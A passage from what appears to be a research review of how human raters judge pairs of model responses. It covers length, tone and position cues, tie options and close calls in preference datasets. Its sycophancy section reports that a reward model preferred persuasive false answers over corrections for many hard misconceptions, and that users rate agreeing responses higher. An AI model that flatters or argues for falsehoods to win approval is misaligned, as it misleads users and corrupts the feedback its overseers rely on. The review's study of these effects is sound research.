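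A juice shopper can simplify the choice by skipping a row in a table. A rater comparing two long responses has to read them to find out which qualities to compare, but can see immediately which one is longer. Raters may well be more tempted to simplify than shoppers, but the juice survey can't show that, or that raters would judge by length.

### Which rules gain weight

In *A Random Rule Model*, Seror (2026) assumes that people choose by simple rules and estimates which rules they use. He applies the model to choices13k, a public dataset with thousands of problems in which people chose between two lotteries. The model uses twelve rules, none with adjustable parameters. Some compare the lotteries' extreme or most likely outcomes, and others are based on the payoffs that stand out most (salience) or on how much a person might regret the choice. Two attention rules apply to nearly every problem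 and represent people who respond by default.

Each rule recommends the left lottery, recommends the right one or abstains. The predicted share choosing left is the total weight of the rules that recommend left, divided by the total weight of the rules that don't abstain. If rules with weights of 0.3 and 0.2 recommend left, one with 0.3 recommends right and one with 0.2 abstains, the prediction is 0.5 divided by 0.8, or 62.5%. The weights depend on features of the problem, which is how the model represents switching.

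As tradeoffs got harder, the weight on regret fell steeply and the weight on the attention and salience rules rose. The increase for salience resembles a switch to a surface cue, while the increase for attention looks closer to carelessness. The attention rules had about half of the weight overall, which Seror takes as a sign of substantial inattention among online participants. In a preference dataset, that much inattention could make raters appear to switch rules even if their reliance on a cue stayed constant.

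The model predicts well, with a mean squared error of 0.0117, against 0.0222 for a neural network version of expected utility theory and 0.0114 for the best benchmark, a more flexible mixture of theories. It also transferred well to a separate dataset, where the best benchmark's accuracy fell sharply. This doesn't prove that anyone switched rules, because Seror fits pooled choices, and people with different fixed rules could produce the same shares. The lottery rules also have no direct counterparts in text, since a response has no most likely payoff.

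### Asking the same person again

Asking each person the same question more than once avoids part of the problem of pooling. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed on up to eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled each time. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

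When people saw the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split, with two or four favouring each patient.

Keswani and colleagues also measured closeness for each participant by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to that person's other answers and using the gap it assigned to the repeated pair. Answers were less stable when the gap was smaller, and somewhat less stable for people who took longer. They conclude that the instability is more than random noise, because it increases with difficulty.

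That conclusion is too strong, because Bradley-Terry noise also makes choices less stable when the options are close. A person with fixed tastes and constant noise would pick the less favoured patient 6% of the time at a gap of 2.75 and 20% of the time at a gap of 1.39. To establish larger noise or a change of criteria, a study would have to find more instability than the gap predicts, not just a link between instability and closeness.

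The 196 participants in the two groups with the most stable answers did concentrate on fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have grown tired, or that their preferences may have become clearer with practice. A rater who stops checking facts and always picks the longer response would also be consistent, so consistency is weak evidence that a rater judged the content.

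The kidney task is more like rating responses than the lotteries are, because it has no official right answer. But participants could see all eight features at once, and none of them was an obvious fallback, as length is for people rating responses.

### Undecided people who have to answer

Swait and Adamowicz cite experiments by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir in which some people put off choosing, looked for other options or kept the default when the options were similar but not identical. They also cite Ravi Dhar's finding that people may decline to choose in order to avoid a difficult tradeoff.

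Dhar and Itamar Simonson (2003), in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice*, examined how letting people decline to choose affects the other options. Options that were average on every dimension lost a disproportionate share, and people became less drawn to compromise options. When forced to choose, some people had apparently picked such options to get out of a difficult decision.

Raters comparing two responses have no compromise option, but those who would rather not choose may similarly avoid the hard choice by guessing that the longer response is better.

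Psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical differences, has a precise model of such guesses. In a typical task, an observer hears two tones and must say which is louder. In *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, Miguel García-Pérez and Rocío Alcalá-Quintana (2017) assume that the observer is undecided when the perceived difference falls within a certain range. An undecided observer who must answer anyway guesses, possibly with a bias towards one position.

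The model shows how a partial rule switch by raters could look like a constant cue. Suppose a rater perceives the quality gap $q$ plus logistic noise, is undecided whenever the perceived gap lies between −1 and 1, and then guesses the longer response 80% of the time. The rater is undecided on 46% of exact ties and on 10% of pairs with a gap of 3. The longer response wins 64% of exact ties. At a gap of 3, the better response wins 96% of the time if it is longer and 90% if it is shorter. The cue weight in log-odds is therefore nearly the same in both cases, 0.57 at an exact tie and 0.51 at a gap of 3.

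The weight is nearly flat even though this rater turns to length only when undecided. Asking raters how hard they found each pair would help reveal such a fallback. *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* asked survey respondents how hard they found their choices instead of inferring difficulty from the options.

Psychophysicists can also cancel a bias towards one position by swapping the order of the tones. Swapping two responses on the screen does the same for a bias towards the left or the right, but it can't cancel a bias towards the longer response, because moving a response doesn't change its length.

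## Experiments in which people judge model responses

To test how length affects raters, a researcher has to rewrite one of the two responses. Several groups have changed a response's length or tone, or had people listen to it instead of reading it. Others have left the responses unchanged and recorded how raters read them, or whether raters remember what they chose. To tell whether raters switch to a cue such as length when two responses are close, or are influenced by it equally in every pair, a study has to vary both the cue and the closeness of the pairs.

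### Reversing which response is longer

*JudgmentBench* comes closest to such a design. Its 51 lawyers compared outputs that a language model had written for 30 legal tasks and had to pick a winner each time. The researchers created three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate) by telling the model how deep, precise and complete its analysis should be. Because the better output was almost always longer, they ran a follow-up in which 12 of the lawyers judged some of their pairs again.

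The researchers kept the excellent output in each pair unchanged and generated a new version of the weaker one. The new version was longer than the excellent output by about as many words as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent output had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version had about 1,400. The last column below gives the cue weight calculated from the two win rates.

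| Pair | Comparisons | Excellent output wins when longer | Excellent output wins when shorter | Cue weight of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 0.68 |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 0.39 |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 0.56 |

Once the weaker output was the longer one, the lawyers preferred it more often than not. To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers used a simple model:

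$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

$L$ is the part of the excellent output's original 20.3-percentage-point advantage over chance that goes with length, and $Q$ is the rest. $L$ is half the drop from 70.3% to 43.7%, or 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for $Q$. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the advantage.

The calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed nothing else. The second assumption is doubtful, because a longer legal analysis may cover more issues. If the extra text improved the weaker outputs enough to take 5 points off $Q$, the share associated with length would be 53%. If the extra text was padding that made them worse and added 5 points to $Q$, the share would be 78%. For this reason, *JudgmentBench* warns against reading the 66%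 as length bias. The share is also uncertain because of sampling error, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 94%.

The follow-up also varied closeness, because excellent and intermediate outputs differ more in quality than excellent and good ones. A rule switch predicts a higher cue weight on the closer pairs, but the weight was lower, at 0.39 compared with 0.68. This could reflect larger noise, but the closer pairs also differed less in length. Excellent outputs were typically twice as long as intermediate ones and 1.4 times as long as good ones. Dividing each weight by the typical difference in length, as a fraction of the excellent output's length, gives about 1.4 in both cases, as expected if the cue's effect were proportional to the difference in length.

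This adjustment may be wrong too. In the original comparisons, the lawyers picked the better output 64.0% of the time when the two word counts were closest and 65.7% of the time when they were furthest apart. They may have noticed which output was longer without caring much about the size of the difference. The 300 judgments from 12 people are too few to show whether the adjustment is right. The 95% interval for the drop in the excellent output's win rate is 15 to 47 points against intermediate outputs and 4 to 34 points against good ones.

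A bigger obstacle is that none of these pairs was clear, and a study of rule switches would need both clear and unclear pairs. With length balanced, the model implies that the excellent output would beat the good one only 54.6% of the time and the intermediate one only 58.6% of the time. The researchers had tried ways of producing quality levels that a language model could tell apart up to 90% of the time, but chose a subtler method to avoid making the comparisons trivial.

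The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, compared with 4.7 minutes to score a single output against a detailed rubric. *JudgmentBench* suggests that some of the time saved may come from heuristics such as favouring the longer output.

### Reading a response or hearing it

Unlike listeners, readers can see how long a response is before they start it. To find out whether this matters, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses. They randomly assigned people to read the responses or hear a computer voice speak them. Both groups got the two responses one after the other. The 94 people who passed an attention check rated each response from 1 to 100, then chose one of the two or called a tie.

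Longer responses earned higher ratings in both groups, but the same increase in length added 4.92 points when people read the response and only 3.52 points when they heard it. Better content alone can't explain this difference, because the words were the same. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners rely less on length because they can't skim a response or see its size. Length might instead impress listeners as much as readers, but listeners have more reason to want a short answer because they have to sit through a long one.

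The evidence for any difference between reading and listening is weak. The p-value was 0.045, and the result depended on the voice. In a follow-up with 30 of the prompts, the effect of length was 5.32 for text and 4.73 for the original voice, but it ranged from 1.83 to 6.68 for three other voices. Only 15 to 17 people heard each new voice, so these estimates are rough, but the choice of voice seems to matter at least as much as whether people read or listen.

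Readers and listeners preferred the same response on 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to chance. They agreed more often when each group's average ratings of the two responses differed widely. All four accounts predict this, because a small influence can reverse a close choice. Broukhim and colleagues didn't test whether people weighted length differently on close pairs. Their ratings would be a poor measure of closeness because they already include the effect of length.

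When readers named a winner, they had rated the two responses 41.7 points apart on average, compared with 3.3 points when they called a tie. Listeners named winners at smaller gaps, 27.9 points on average. Under forced choice, participants would also have had to name winners for pairs they rated 3 or 4 points apart, and length could have decided many of those choices. The study had no forced-choice group, so the number is unknown.

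The experiment also provides some evidence about tiredness, the other possible reason for raters to fall back on a simple cue such as length. Readers sped up considerably during the session, but their average ratings didn't drift. Broukhim and colleagues attribute this to practice rather than declining effort. But a tired rater who relies more on length could rate long responses higher and short ones lower without changing the average. Measuring whether the effect of length grew during the session would be a better check.

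### Confident tone and persuasive falsehoods

A confident tone can affect how raters judge the facts in a response, whereas a rater can, in principle, see that a response is long and still judge its facts separately. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the effect of tone with models now several generations old, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B. The researchers used a hidden instruction to make a model answer authoritatively, as if it knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if it didn't. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

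Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They found more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the answers, and they acknowledge that their annotations weren't strictly unbiased.

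Tone swayed these raters even though they were looking for errors, because confident writing made errors harder to notice or easier to forgive. In a comparison between two responses, this would raise the perceived quality of the more assertive one. Tone would act as a constant cue if facts were equally hard to check on every pair, but it might count for more on pairs where facts were harder to check. Raters would then appear to switch rules even though they had been judging accuracy throughout.

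Raters also found it hard to judge accuracy separately from other qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers to the wrong prompt. Crowdworkers rated these as less factual as well as less relevant, although they had been instructed to judge factuality in absolute terms. A poor first impression seems to have affected their ratings on the other criteria.

Raters also gave assertive answers higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality. Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may have sounded more assertive. Their experiment shows that tone affects perceived accuracy, but they didn't vary how close two answers were in quality, so it doesn't show whether the effect is larger on near-ties.

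Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, varied how hard it was to spot a falsehood. They collected 266 misconceptions, ranging from "vaccines are dangerous" (easy) to "all rocks are solid" (hard), and sorted them into eight levels by the probability of being true that the language model Claude 2 gave each one. For every misconception, crowdworkers compared two responses, one correcting it and one arguing for it. To make the false responses persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five people judged each pair without looking anything up, which gave 1,330 comparisons.

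The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful response to the persuasive false one, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to spot. The reward model used to train Claude 2, which was itself trained partly on human choices, scored the false response higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

A cue whose weight stays constant can produce the same trend, because it decides a larger share of hard choices than of easy ones. The researchers could not test whether the weight of persuasive writing changes, because all of their falsehoods were persuasive and the test requires unpersuasive ones at each level too.

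One response in each pair was always wrong, so these pairs weren't near-ties in true accuracy either. Only the gap that raters could perceive shrank. Some raters may have chosen the false response because they believed the misconception. The difficulty scale is also crude. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true, so most of the eight levels differ by less than a percentage point.

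The crowdworkers were judging somebody else's misconception, which should have made it easier to be impartial. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews other studies in which users gave higher quality ratings to responses that agreed with them.

### What raters read and remember

Choices alone can't show whether a rater compared the content of two responses. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) therefore recorded what raters looked at. Their interface blurred all the text, and raters moved the mouse over words to uncover them. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs from a public dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful assistants.

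Many raters decided before they had read everything. They rarely skipped words at the start of a response and skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the response they rejected. On average they skipped 21.7 words of the rejected response and 15.6 of the chosen one. De Langis and colleagues suspect that raters often recognise the worse response early and stop reading it. Raters could also be rejecting a response because they missed its best part.

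Blurring hides the words of a response but not its length, so a rater who stops reading halfway through still knows that there is more. The rater can then favour the response for its length without having checked any of the claims in the unread half.

Raters reread text in 54% of trials, most often in the response they ended up choosing. Raters who agreed with each other reread more often, while those who disagreed switched between the two responses more often and read about 7% more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. This is weak evidence that raters slow down on close pairs, as the drift-diffusion model predicts, rather than falling back on a quick heuristic. It is weak because raters may also disagree when their tastes differ, even if the pair isn't close.

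The study's only direct measure of closeness was a language model's score of how similar the two responses were in meaning. Rereading didn't vary with this score. But similarity in meaning is a poor guide to closeness in quality. The two Paris answers would probably score as very similar whether or not the date was right. De Langis and colleagues also didn't manipulate length or any other cue, so we can't tell from their records whether people relied more on a cue when pairs were close.

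*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters could recognise their own choices. The experiment adapts a classic study of choice blindness, in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and often failed to notice when the experimenter handed them the other photograph. Wu's 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of model responses. After some of the comparisons, participants saw the chosen response alone on a new page and had to give a reason for choosing it. Four of these pages showed the rejected response instead.

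Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Their explanations still suggest that they had real reasons for their choices. In 69 cases the explanation matched the response they had originally picked, even though the page showed the other one. In 42 cases it matched the response on the page, and in 71 it was too vague to match either ("Good response. I like it"). About a third of the time, participants seem to have remembered something about their choice without noticing the swap. Language models classified most of the explanations, so the exact counts are uncertain.

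People should miss more swaps when the two responses are close, but Wu doesn't report whether they did. The paper's evidence on strength of preference comes from a separate experiment that used language models as judges. These models were more likely to accept a false statement about their choice when their original preference was "weak". But Wu called a preference weak whenever it disagreed with the recorded human label, and a model can disagree with that label even when its preference is strong. The human data therefore don't directly support Wu's claim that ambiguous pairs are the most susceptible.

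A missed swap also doesn't show why the rater made the original choice. They may have compared the facts and forgotten them a few seconds later, or picked the longer response without reading either one.

### Crossing quality, length and the tie option

None of these six studies controlled both the quality gap and a cue while also testing both forced choice and a tie option. One experiment could do all of this. Researchers would choose questions whose answers they know and tell raters to judge only accuracy. In each pair, one response would have no errors and the other would have zero, one or four planted errors. Every response would have a short version and a long version that repeats the same claims in more words. At each quality gap, the more accurate response would be longer in some pairs and shorter in others. When neither response had errors, one would be long and the other short.

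Half the raters, chosen at random, would have to pick a winner in each pair, while the other half could also call a tie. All raters could skip pairs they couldn't judge. Each rater would see every combination of quality gap and length, because otherwise differences between raters could look like a change in the rule they use to decide.

Some of the planted errors should be easy to check, such as an incorrect sum, and others hard, such as the wrong year for a minor battle. This would separate the number of errors from the difficulty of finding them, which the misconception experiment couldn't do. A few pairs with an obvious winner would show how often raters answer at random. Independent checkers would also have to confirm that the long versions contain no new claims, or the experiment would have the same problem as the rewritten legal outputs.

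The two label formats can separate raters who look identical under forced choice. The first rater in the table is the invented one from the indecision model, who ignores length unless undecided and then picks the longer response 80% of the time. The second rater is undecided over the same range but guesses evenly, and for this rater length adds 0.72 to the perceived advantage of the longer response on every pair.

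| Result | Length only when undecided | Constant cue |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice: longer response wins an exact tie | 64% | 64% |
| Forced choice: cue weight at a quality gap of 3 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Tie option: rater calls an exact tie a tie | 46% | 42% |
| Tie option: longer response's share of the other votes | 50% | 74% |

With a tie option, the first rater can call a tie instead of guessing, so length no longer affects the choice. The second rater still favours the longer response, because length has already changed how good it seems. In 200 pairs of exactly equal quality, raters would pick a winner in about 110, and the standard error on the longer response's share would be under 5 points, small enough to distinguish the first rater's 50% from the second's 74%. With forced choice alone, researchers would need about 2,400 comparisons at a quality gap of 3 before the difference between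 cue weights of 0.51 and 0.69 was twice its standard error.

The tie option works less well if raters are reluctant to use it. If the first rater called a tie only half the time when undecided and guessed the other half, the longer response would still win 59% of the votes that weren't ties.

It would also miss a rater who, on hard pairs, judges which response is longer instead of which is more accurate and feels sure of the answer, because that rater has no reason to call a tie. On exact ties, this rater's votes would look like those of a rater who gives length the same weight on every pair. The two would differ only on clear pairs, where length would have almost no effect on the first rater's votes.

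## Close calls in recorded preference datasets

Developers of reward models have far more human comparisons than any of these experiments collected. Nobody deliberately varied length or quality in that data, but some of it records how strongly raters preferred one response over the other, which gives a rough way to identify close calls.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released one such dataset from Nvidia in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Raters saw a prompt and two responses, and first scored each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. They then chose one of six labels, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", covered pairs too poor to be worth comparing. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to stop raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look more closely at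 small differences. Some raters evidently still saw no difference, because they chose a winner and then wrote that the two responses were equal.

Three to five people judged most pairs, and the published figures describe the averages of their labels. Wang and colleagues coded the labels from −3 (Response 1 much better) to 3 (Response 2 much better), with no 0. For each pair, they averaged the three most similar labels and rounded the result, dropping the pair if those three labels were more than two points apart. Three labels that close together can favor different responses only if all three are "slightly better", and their average then rounds to 0. So on the 22% of pairs labelled 0, raters slightly preferred different responses. On nearly all the other pairs, at least three raters agreed on the winner.

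### An imbalance among slight preferences

Response 2 won more often than Response 1, and most of the difference came from slight preferences. The second row of the table is the third row minus the first.

| Averaged label | Response 2 wins | Response 1 wins | Difference in points | Response 2's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 18.5% | 14.8% | 3.7 | 55.6% |
| Better or much better | 23.1% | 21.7% | 1.4 | 51.6% |
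| All preferences | 41.6% | 36.5% | 5.1 | 53.3% |

With about 9,100 pairs, the gap between 55.6% and 51.6% is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The average label, 0.0649, implies that the two "much better" categories differed by no more than about 0.3 points.

Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Response 2 may have come from stronger models more often, or raters may have favoured the response they saw last.

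Response 2 leads by 3.7 points in slight preferences and 1.4 in stronger ones, a pattern that is hard to explain by supposing that it came from stronger models. Being slightly better on average would shift the whole distribution of perceived quality gaps towards Response 2. Some pairs labelled 0 would become slight preferences for it, but some slight preferences for it would become stronger ones, so the slight category would gain little. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, a shift big enough to produce the total difference of 5.1 points would put about 1.1 points in the slight preferences and 4.0 in the stronger ones. A distribution with somewhat fatter tails, such as the double exponential, would not fit either, because Response 2's share would then be the same at every strength.

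A constant bonus for the second position would cause the same shift if it affected the strength label as well as the choice of winner, but it may not have affected both. Under the guidelines, raters were to choose "much better" if one answer was correct and the other wasn't, and "slightly better" only if the responses didn't differ in correctness or in following instructions. A rater could pick the winner on overall impression, with a small constant bonus for the later response, and then use these criteria to choose the strength. The bonus would then flip many close pairs and few clear ones, as in the table. The imbalance is therefore better evidence against uneven sampling than against a constant position bonus.

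A weak positional tiebreak would also fit the data. If every pair labelled 0 was a pure toss-up judged independently by three raters, toss-ups would make up about 30% of the dataset, including those on which all three happened to agree. Raters would have to pick Response 2 on 58% of these toss-ups to account for the whole 3.7-point difference.

The helpfulness scores suggest that raters already favored Response 2 before they had to choose a winner. Raters gave these scores first and could have scored both responses equally, but they scored Response 2 higher than Response 1 in 39.3% of pairs and lower in 33.9%. Unless they later changed their scores to match their choices, this is evidence against the explanation that they favored Response 2 to break ties when forced to choose. Randomly swapping the responses would distinguish a position effect from a difference in quality, because only a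 position effect would keep favoring the second slot.

If developers assign responses to slots at random, a rater's habit of choosing by position does less harm than a habit of choosing by length. A Bradley-Terry reward model scores each response separately, without its slot as an input, so the position habit only adds noise to the labels.

### Agreement and stated reasons

When the labels were averaged, 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores still had a winner. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons pick up differences too small to show on the five-point scale. But raters who all preferred the better-formatted response would produce the same agreement.

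Guessing could produce much of this agreement. If raters choose between two "slightly better" labels by tossing a coin, three raters will all agree 25% of the time. Because the averaging keeps only the three most similar labels, those three will match 62.5% of the time with four raters and 100% of the time with five. Without knowing how many raters labeled each pair, we can't tell much from the 45.5% about whether they saw a real difference.

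The raters' written explanations are better evidence of what they thought they were judging. A language model classified 61.4% of them as discussing correctness or completeness, 23.6% as discussing verbosity or brevity, and only 5.9% as mentioning stylistic qualities such as friendliness or an authoritative tone. Wang and colleagues conclude that their guidance kept raters focused on substance, but a rater swayed by length may sincerely describe the longer response as more complete. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that people's reasons for choosing a response were closely associated with how they perceived it on the quality in question (a standardised association of 0.55) and barely associated with its extra length (0.03). Wang and colleagues also don't break the explanations down by strength of preference, so they can't show whether raters gave different reasons for close calls.

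### When the guidelines ask for a tiebreaker

Raters who change criteria on close pairs may be doing what they were told. Wang and colleagues asked their raters to prioritize instruction following and correctness, then formatting and clarity. If two responses were tied in all other respects, raters were to prefer the shorter one, or use their own judgment if the lengths were the same. This rule favors shorter responses in the closest pairs, the opposite of the "longer is better" fallback that Shah and colleagues describe.

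It also makes the dataset a good place to look for that fallback. If raters prefer longer responses in the closest pairs, the guidelines can't be the direct cause. But formatting would complicate the analysis, because it ranks above brevity and often adds length. The guidelines' example of a slight preference compares two correct explanations of photosynthesis. The longer one, with numbered stages and bullet points, is preferred for its style, formatting and additional facts. A rater could easily learn from this example to choose the longer answer in close calls.

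Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, gave a similar instruction to raters who were checking an automatic scoring system. The raters compared two responses to a question and could see the correct answer. They were told to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the responses were tied in correctness and in how they handled hints in the prompt, some of which were misleading. They could also call a tie.

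The raters seem to have hardly used the style tiebreaker. On the four measures that each covered a single kind of prompt, they agreed with the automatic scorer on 97% to nearly 100% of pairs. The scorer checks only final answers, so raters who often broke ties on style would have named winners where it found none. Wang and colleagues' raters could look facts up online, but they had no reference answer and no tie option, so they had more reason to use a tiebreaker.

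The instructions can also make accuracy a tiebreaker. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) asked three postgraduates to compare model outputs first on harmlessness and then on helpfulness. The raters were to compare accuracy, completeness and fluency only if the responses were roughly equal on both. Following these instructions would mean checking facts more carefully on close pairs. But Liu and colleagues expected each judgment to take 20 seconds on average, which leaves little time to check facts, and fluency is much quicker to judge.

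Sun and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used these labels for evaluation, not to train reward models. Still, if style matters more on close pairs, raters may have been following the guidelines rather than taking a shortcut, so the guidelines are worth checking first.

### Weights that change with the question

In the PRISM ratings, people gave more weight to response length when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial.

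Other weights moved in the opposite direction. On controversial topics, Chen and colleagues found that the weight on relevance (measured by how similar the response was in meaning to the prompt) fell by 1.43 points, and the penalty for refusals and disclaimers shrank by 1.18. Larger noise would have reduced the weight on length as well, so participants seem to have applied different criteria to different kinds of question. This may have been reasonable, since a fair answer on immigration policy probably needs to be longer than a dinner recipe.

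This isn't evidence about close pairs, because a controversial prompt may get one excellent answer and three poor ones, while a recipe request may get four equally good answers. Participants also didn't have to break ties, because they could give equally good responses the same rating. A fallback that people use only when forced to name a winner wouldn't show up in these ratings. Many of the responses weren't close, since the median gap between the highest and lowest ratings in a conversation was 52 points.

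Later in each conversation, participants rated two responses from the same model, which were probably closer in quality than responses from different models. For these pairs, the weight on length was 1.84 points per standard deviation, compared with 5.56 for the opening responses. At face value, length mattered less on the closer pairs, the opposite of what we would expect if raters relied more on length when quality was similar. But two responses from one model probably also differ less in length, so a standard deviation may cover fewer words.

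### Asking again after three days

A dataset that records preference strength can also show whether weak preferences last. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected judgments from 87 people on answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. In each pair, one response drew on stored details about the person and the other didn't. Participants compared the two on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

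| First judgment | Pairs | Same response preferred again |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| Total | 75 | 68.0% |

The 15-point difference has a 95% interval from about −7 to 37, and the true uncertainty is probably greater because only ten people made the judgments. If the difference is real, constant noise is enough to explain it, as it was for the kidney comparisons. Reward gaps of 1.7 and 0.9 would produce these two repeat rates.

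Raters who always picked the longer response when undecided would have made the same choices again. The low repeat rate for slight preferences is therefore evidence against raters always using such a rule, but not against their using it occasionally. Some of the inconsistent answers may also have been changes to "about the same" rather than reversals, since the test counted both as inconsistent.

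Participants in this test could call the responses about the same, so their slight preferences weren't forced. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the "slightly better" labels also include pairs that raters would have called ties, so they may be even less stable. For the repeat test, the researchers had selected pairs in which using the stored details made a substantial difference, so a slight preference often meant weighing two quite different answers, not near-copies. Shubatt and Yang's experiments suggest that such comparisons are especially prone to error.

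Because the slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers used only the 291 pairs with a clear preference to predict which response people would choose. Two surface cues, the number of headings and length, had the largest weights. An increase of one standard deviation added 0.65 to the log-odds of being preferred for headings, 0.57 for length, and 0.39 for the relevance of the stored details to the question. Headings and length may have tracked quality, but their large weights on clear preferences are hard to reconcile with the idea that raters use such cues only when they can't decide.

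### No independent measure of closeness

Fitting the same weights to the slight preferences, of which the study left out as many as 382, would be a misleading test of whether length counts for more there, because the strength a rater reports already includes the effect of length. Suppose two responses are equal in quality, length adds a constant 0.4 to the log-odds, and raters say "much better" whenever the perceived gap, including the usual logistic noise, is larger than 1. The weight on length would then be 0.18 among slight preferences and 0.58 among strong ones. Length would appear to matter less on close calls even though its effect is constant, and a real shift toward relying on length could go unnoticed.

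The analyses of HelpSteer2-Preference, PRISM and the memory data show that weak preferences are less balanced between the two positions than strong ones and perhaps less stable, and that cue weights vary with the question. None of them estimates whether raters give surface cues such as length more weight as an independently measured quality gap narrows.

A language model could measure how close each pair is, but it would add its own biases. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair in Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset four times, and called a pair "vague" if the verdicts split two and two. Of about 76,000 training pairs, 2,368 (3.1%) were vague. But if GPT-4 were equally likely to choose either response, four independent verdicts would split evenly only 37.5% of the time, so this method would miss most such pairs. The prompt also listed the human-preferred response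 first, so if GPT-4 favoured the first position, it would have agreed with the humans too often and some close pairs would have looked clear.

HelpSteer2-Preference is a better starting point, because several people scored the correctness of every response. With the individual labels, an analyst could sort pairs by the scores of all the raters but one, then test how strongly length influenced the remaining rater's choice. If raters share a bias towards longer responses, it may also affect their correctness scores, so scores from specialists who check the facts would be better still. The dataset is large enough to make the test worthwhile. With 2,000 pairs at a quality gap of 3, the standard error on a cue weight of 0.4 would be about 0.11, compared with 0.34 for 200 pairs.

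## What tie votes and skips record, and what is lost when skips are discarded

Raters can report that two responses are close if the interface lets them call a tie. But they call ties and skip pairs for several reasons, only some of which indicate that the responses are close.

### Five judgments behind one button

Two answers to a simple question can be equally good if both are correct, or equally bad if both are wrong. In an example Wang and colleagues gave their raters, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The two responses, 8 pm and 10 pm, are both wrong, since the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day.

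In other cases, the rater doesn't know how close the responses are. A rater who isn't a pharmacist can't tell which of two answers about a drug interaction is right, though a pharmacist might see at once that one is dangerous. A rater may also understand both responses but be unable to compare them, for example when one reply to a grieving person is kinder and the other more practical. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) notes that for some subjective preferences, it is often not feasible to determine which response is better. Some raters also don't want to read two long answers.

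Being unable to compare two replies is different from finding them equal. If a rater finds two replies equally good, correcting a typo in one of them should tip the choice. A rater torn between a kinder reply and a more practical one will still be torn after the correction. A tie label misrepresents this second rater's judgment because it pulls the gap between the replies' fitted rewards towards zero, where correcting a typo is enough to decide which reply scores higher.

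Labelling interfaces group these judgments differently, as the table shows for the video clips that Christiano and colleagues used, the HelpSteer2-Preference data, and Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people write a prompt, get answers from two anonymous models and vote.

| What the rater thinks | Robot and Atari clips | HelpSteer2-Preference | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
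| Equally good | "Tie" | "Slightly better", usually for the shorter response | "Tie" |
| Equally bad | "Tie" | "Neither response is valid" if both fail badly | "Both are bad" |
| Can't tell | "Can't tell" | Skip | No button |
| Can't compare | "Can't tell" | "Slightly better" or skip | No button |

Sun and colleagues gave raters one button for equally good responses and another for "Both bad / cannot judge". Two answers that a rater knows are wrong therefore get the same label as two the rater can't assess. None of these interfaces has a button for raters who don't want to make the effort, and those raters may press any of the existing buttons.

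### "Tie" and "can't tell" in the 2017 protocol

Christiano and colleagues explained the difference between a tie and "can't tell" in their written instructions. For a task in which a simulated robot had to keep a pendulum pointing up, they told contractors to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen, and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen.

A tie label changes the rewards during training, whereas a skipped pair has no effect on them. Suppose the reward model scores two responses 2 apart. A label that confirms this gap pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.12, while a tie label pushes them together with a strength of $\sigma(2) - 0.5 = 0.38$. If the gap is right and the rater pressed "tie" only because they couldn't tell, it takes about three correct labels to offset that tie label.

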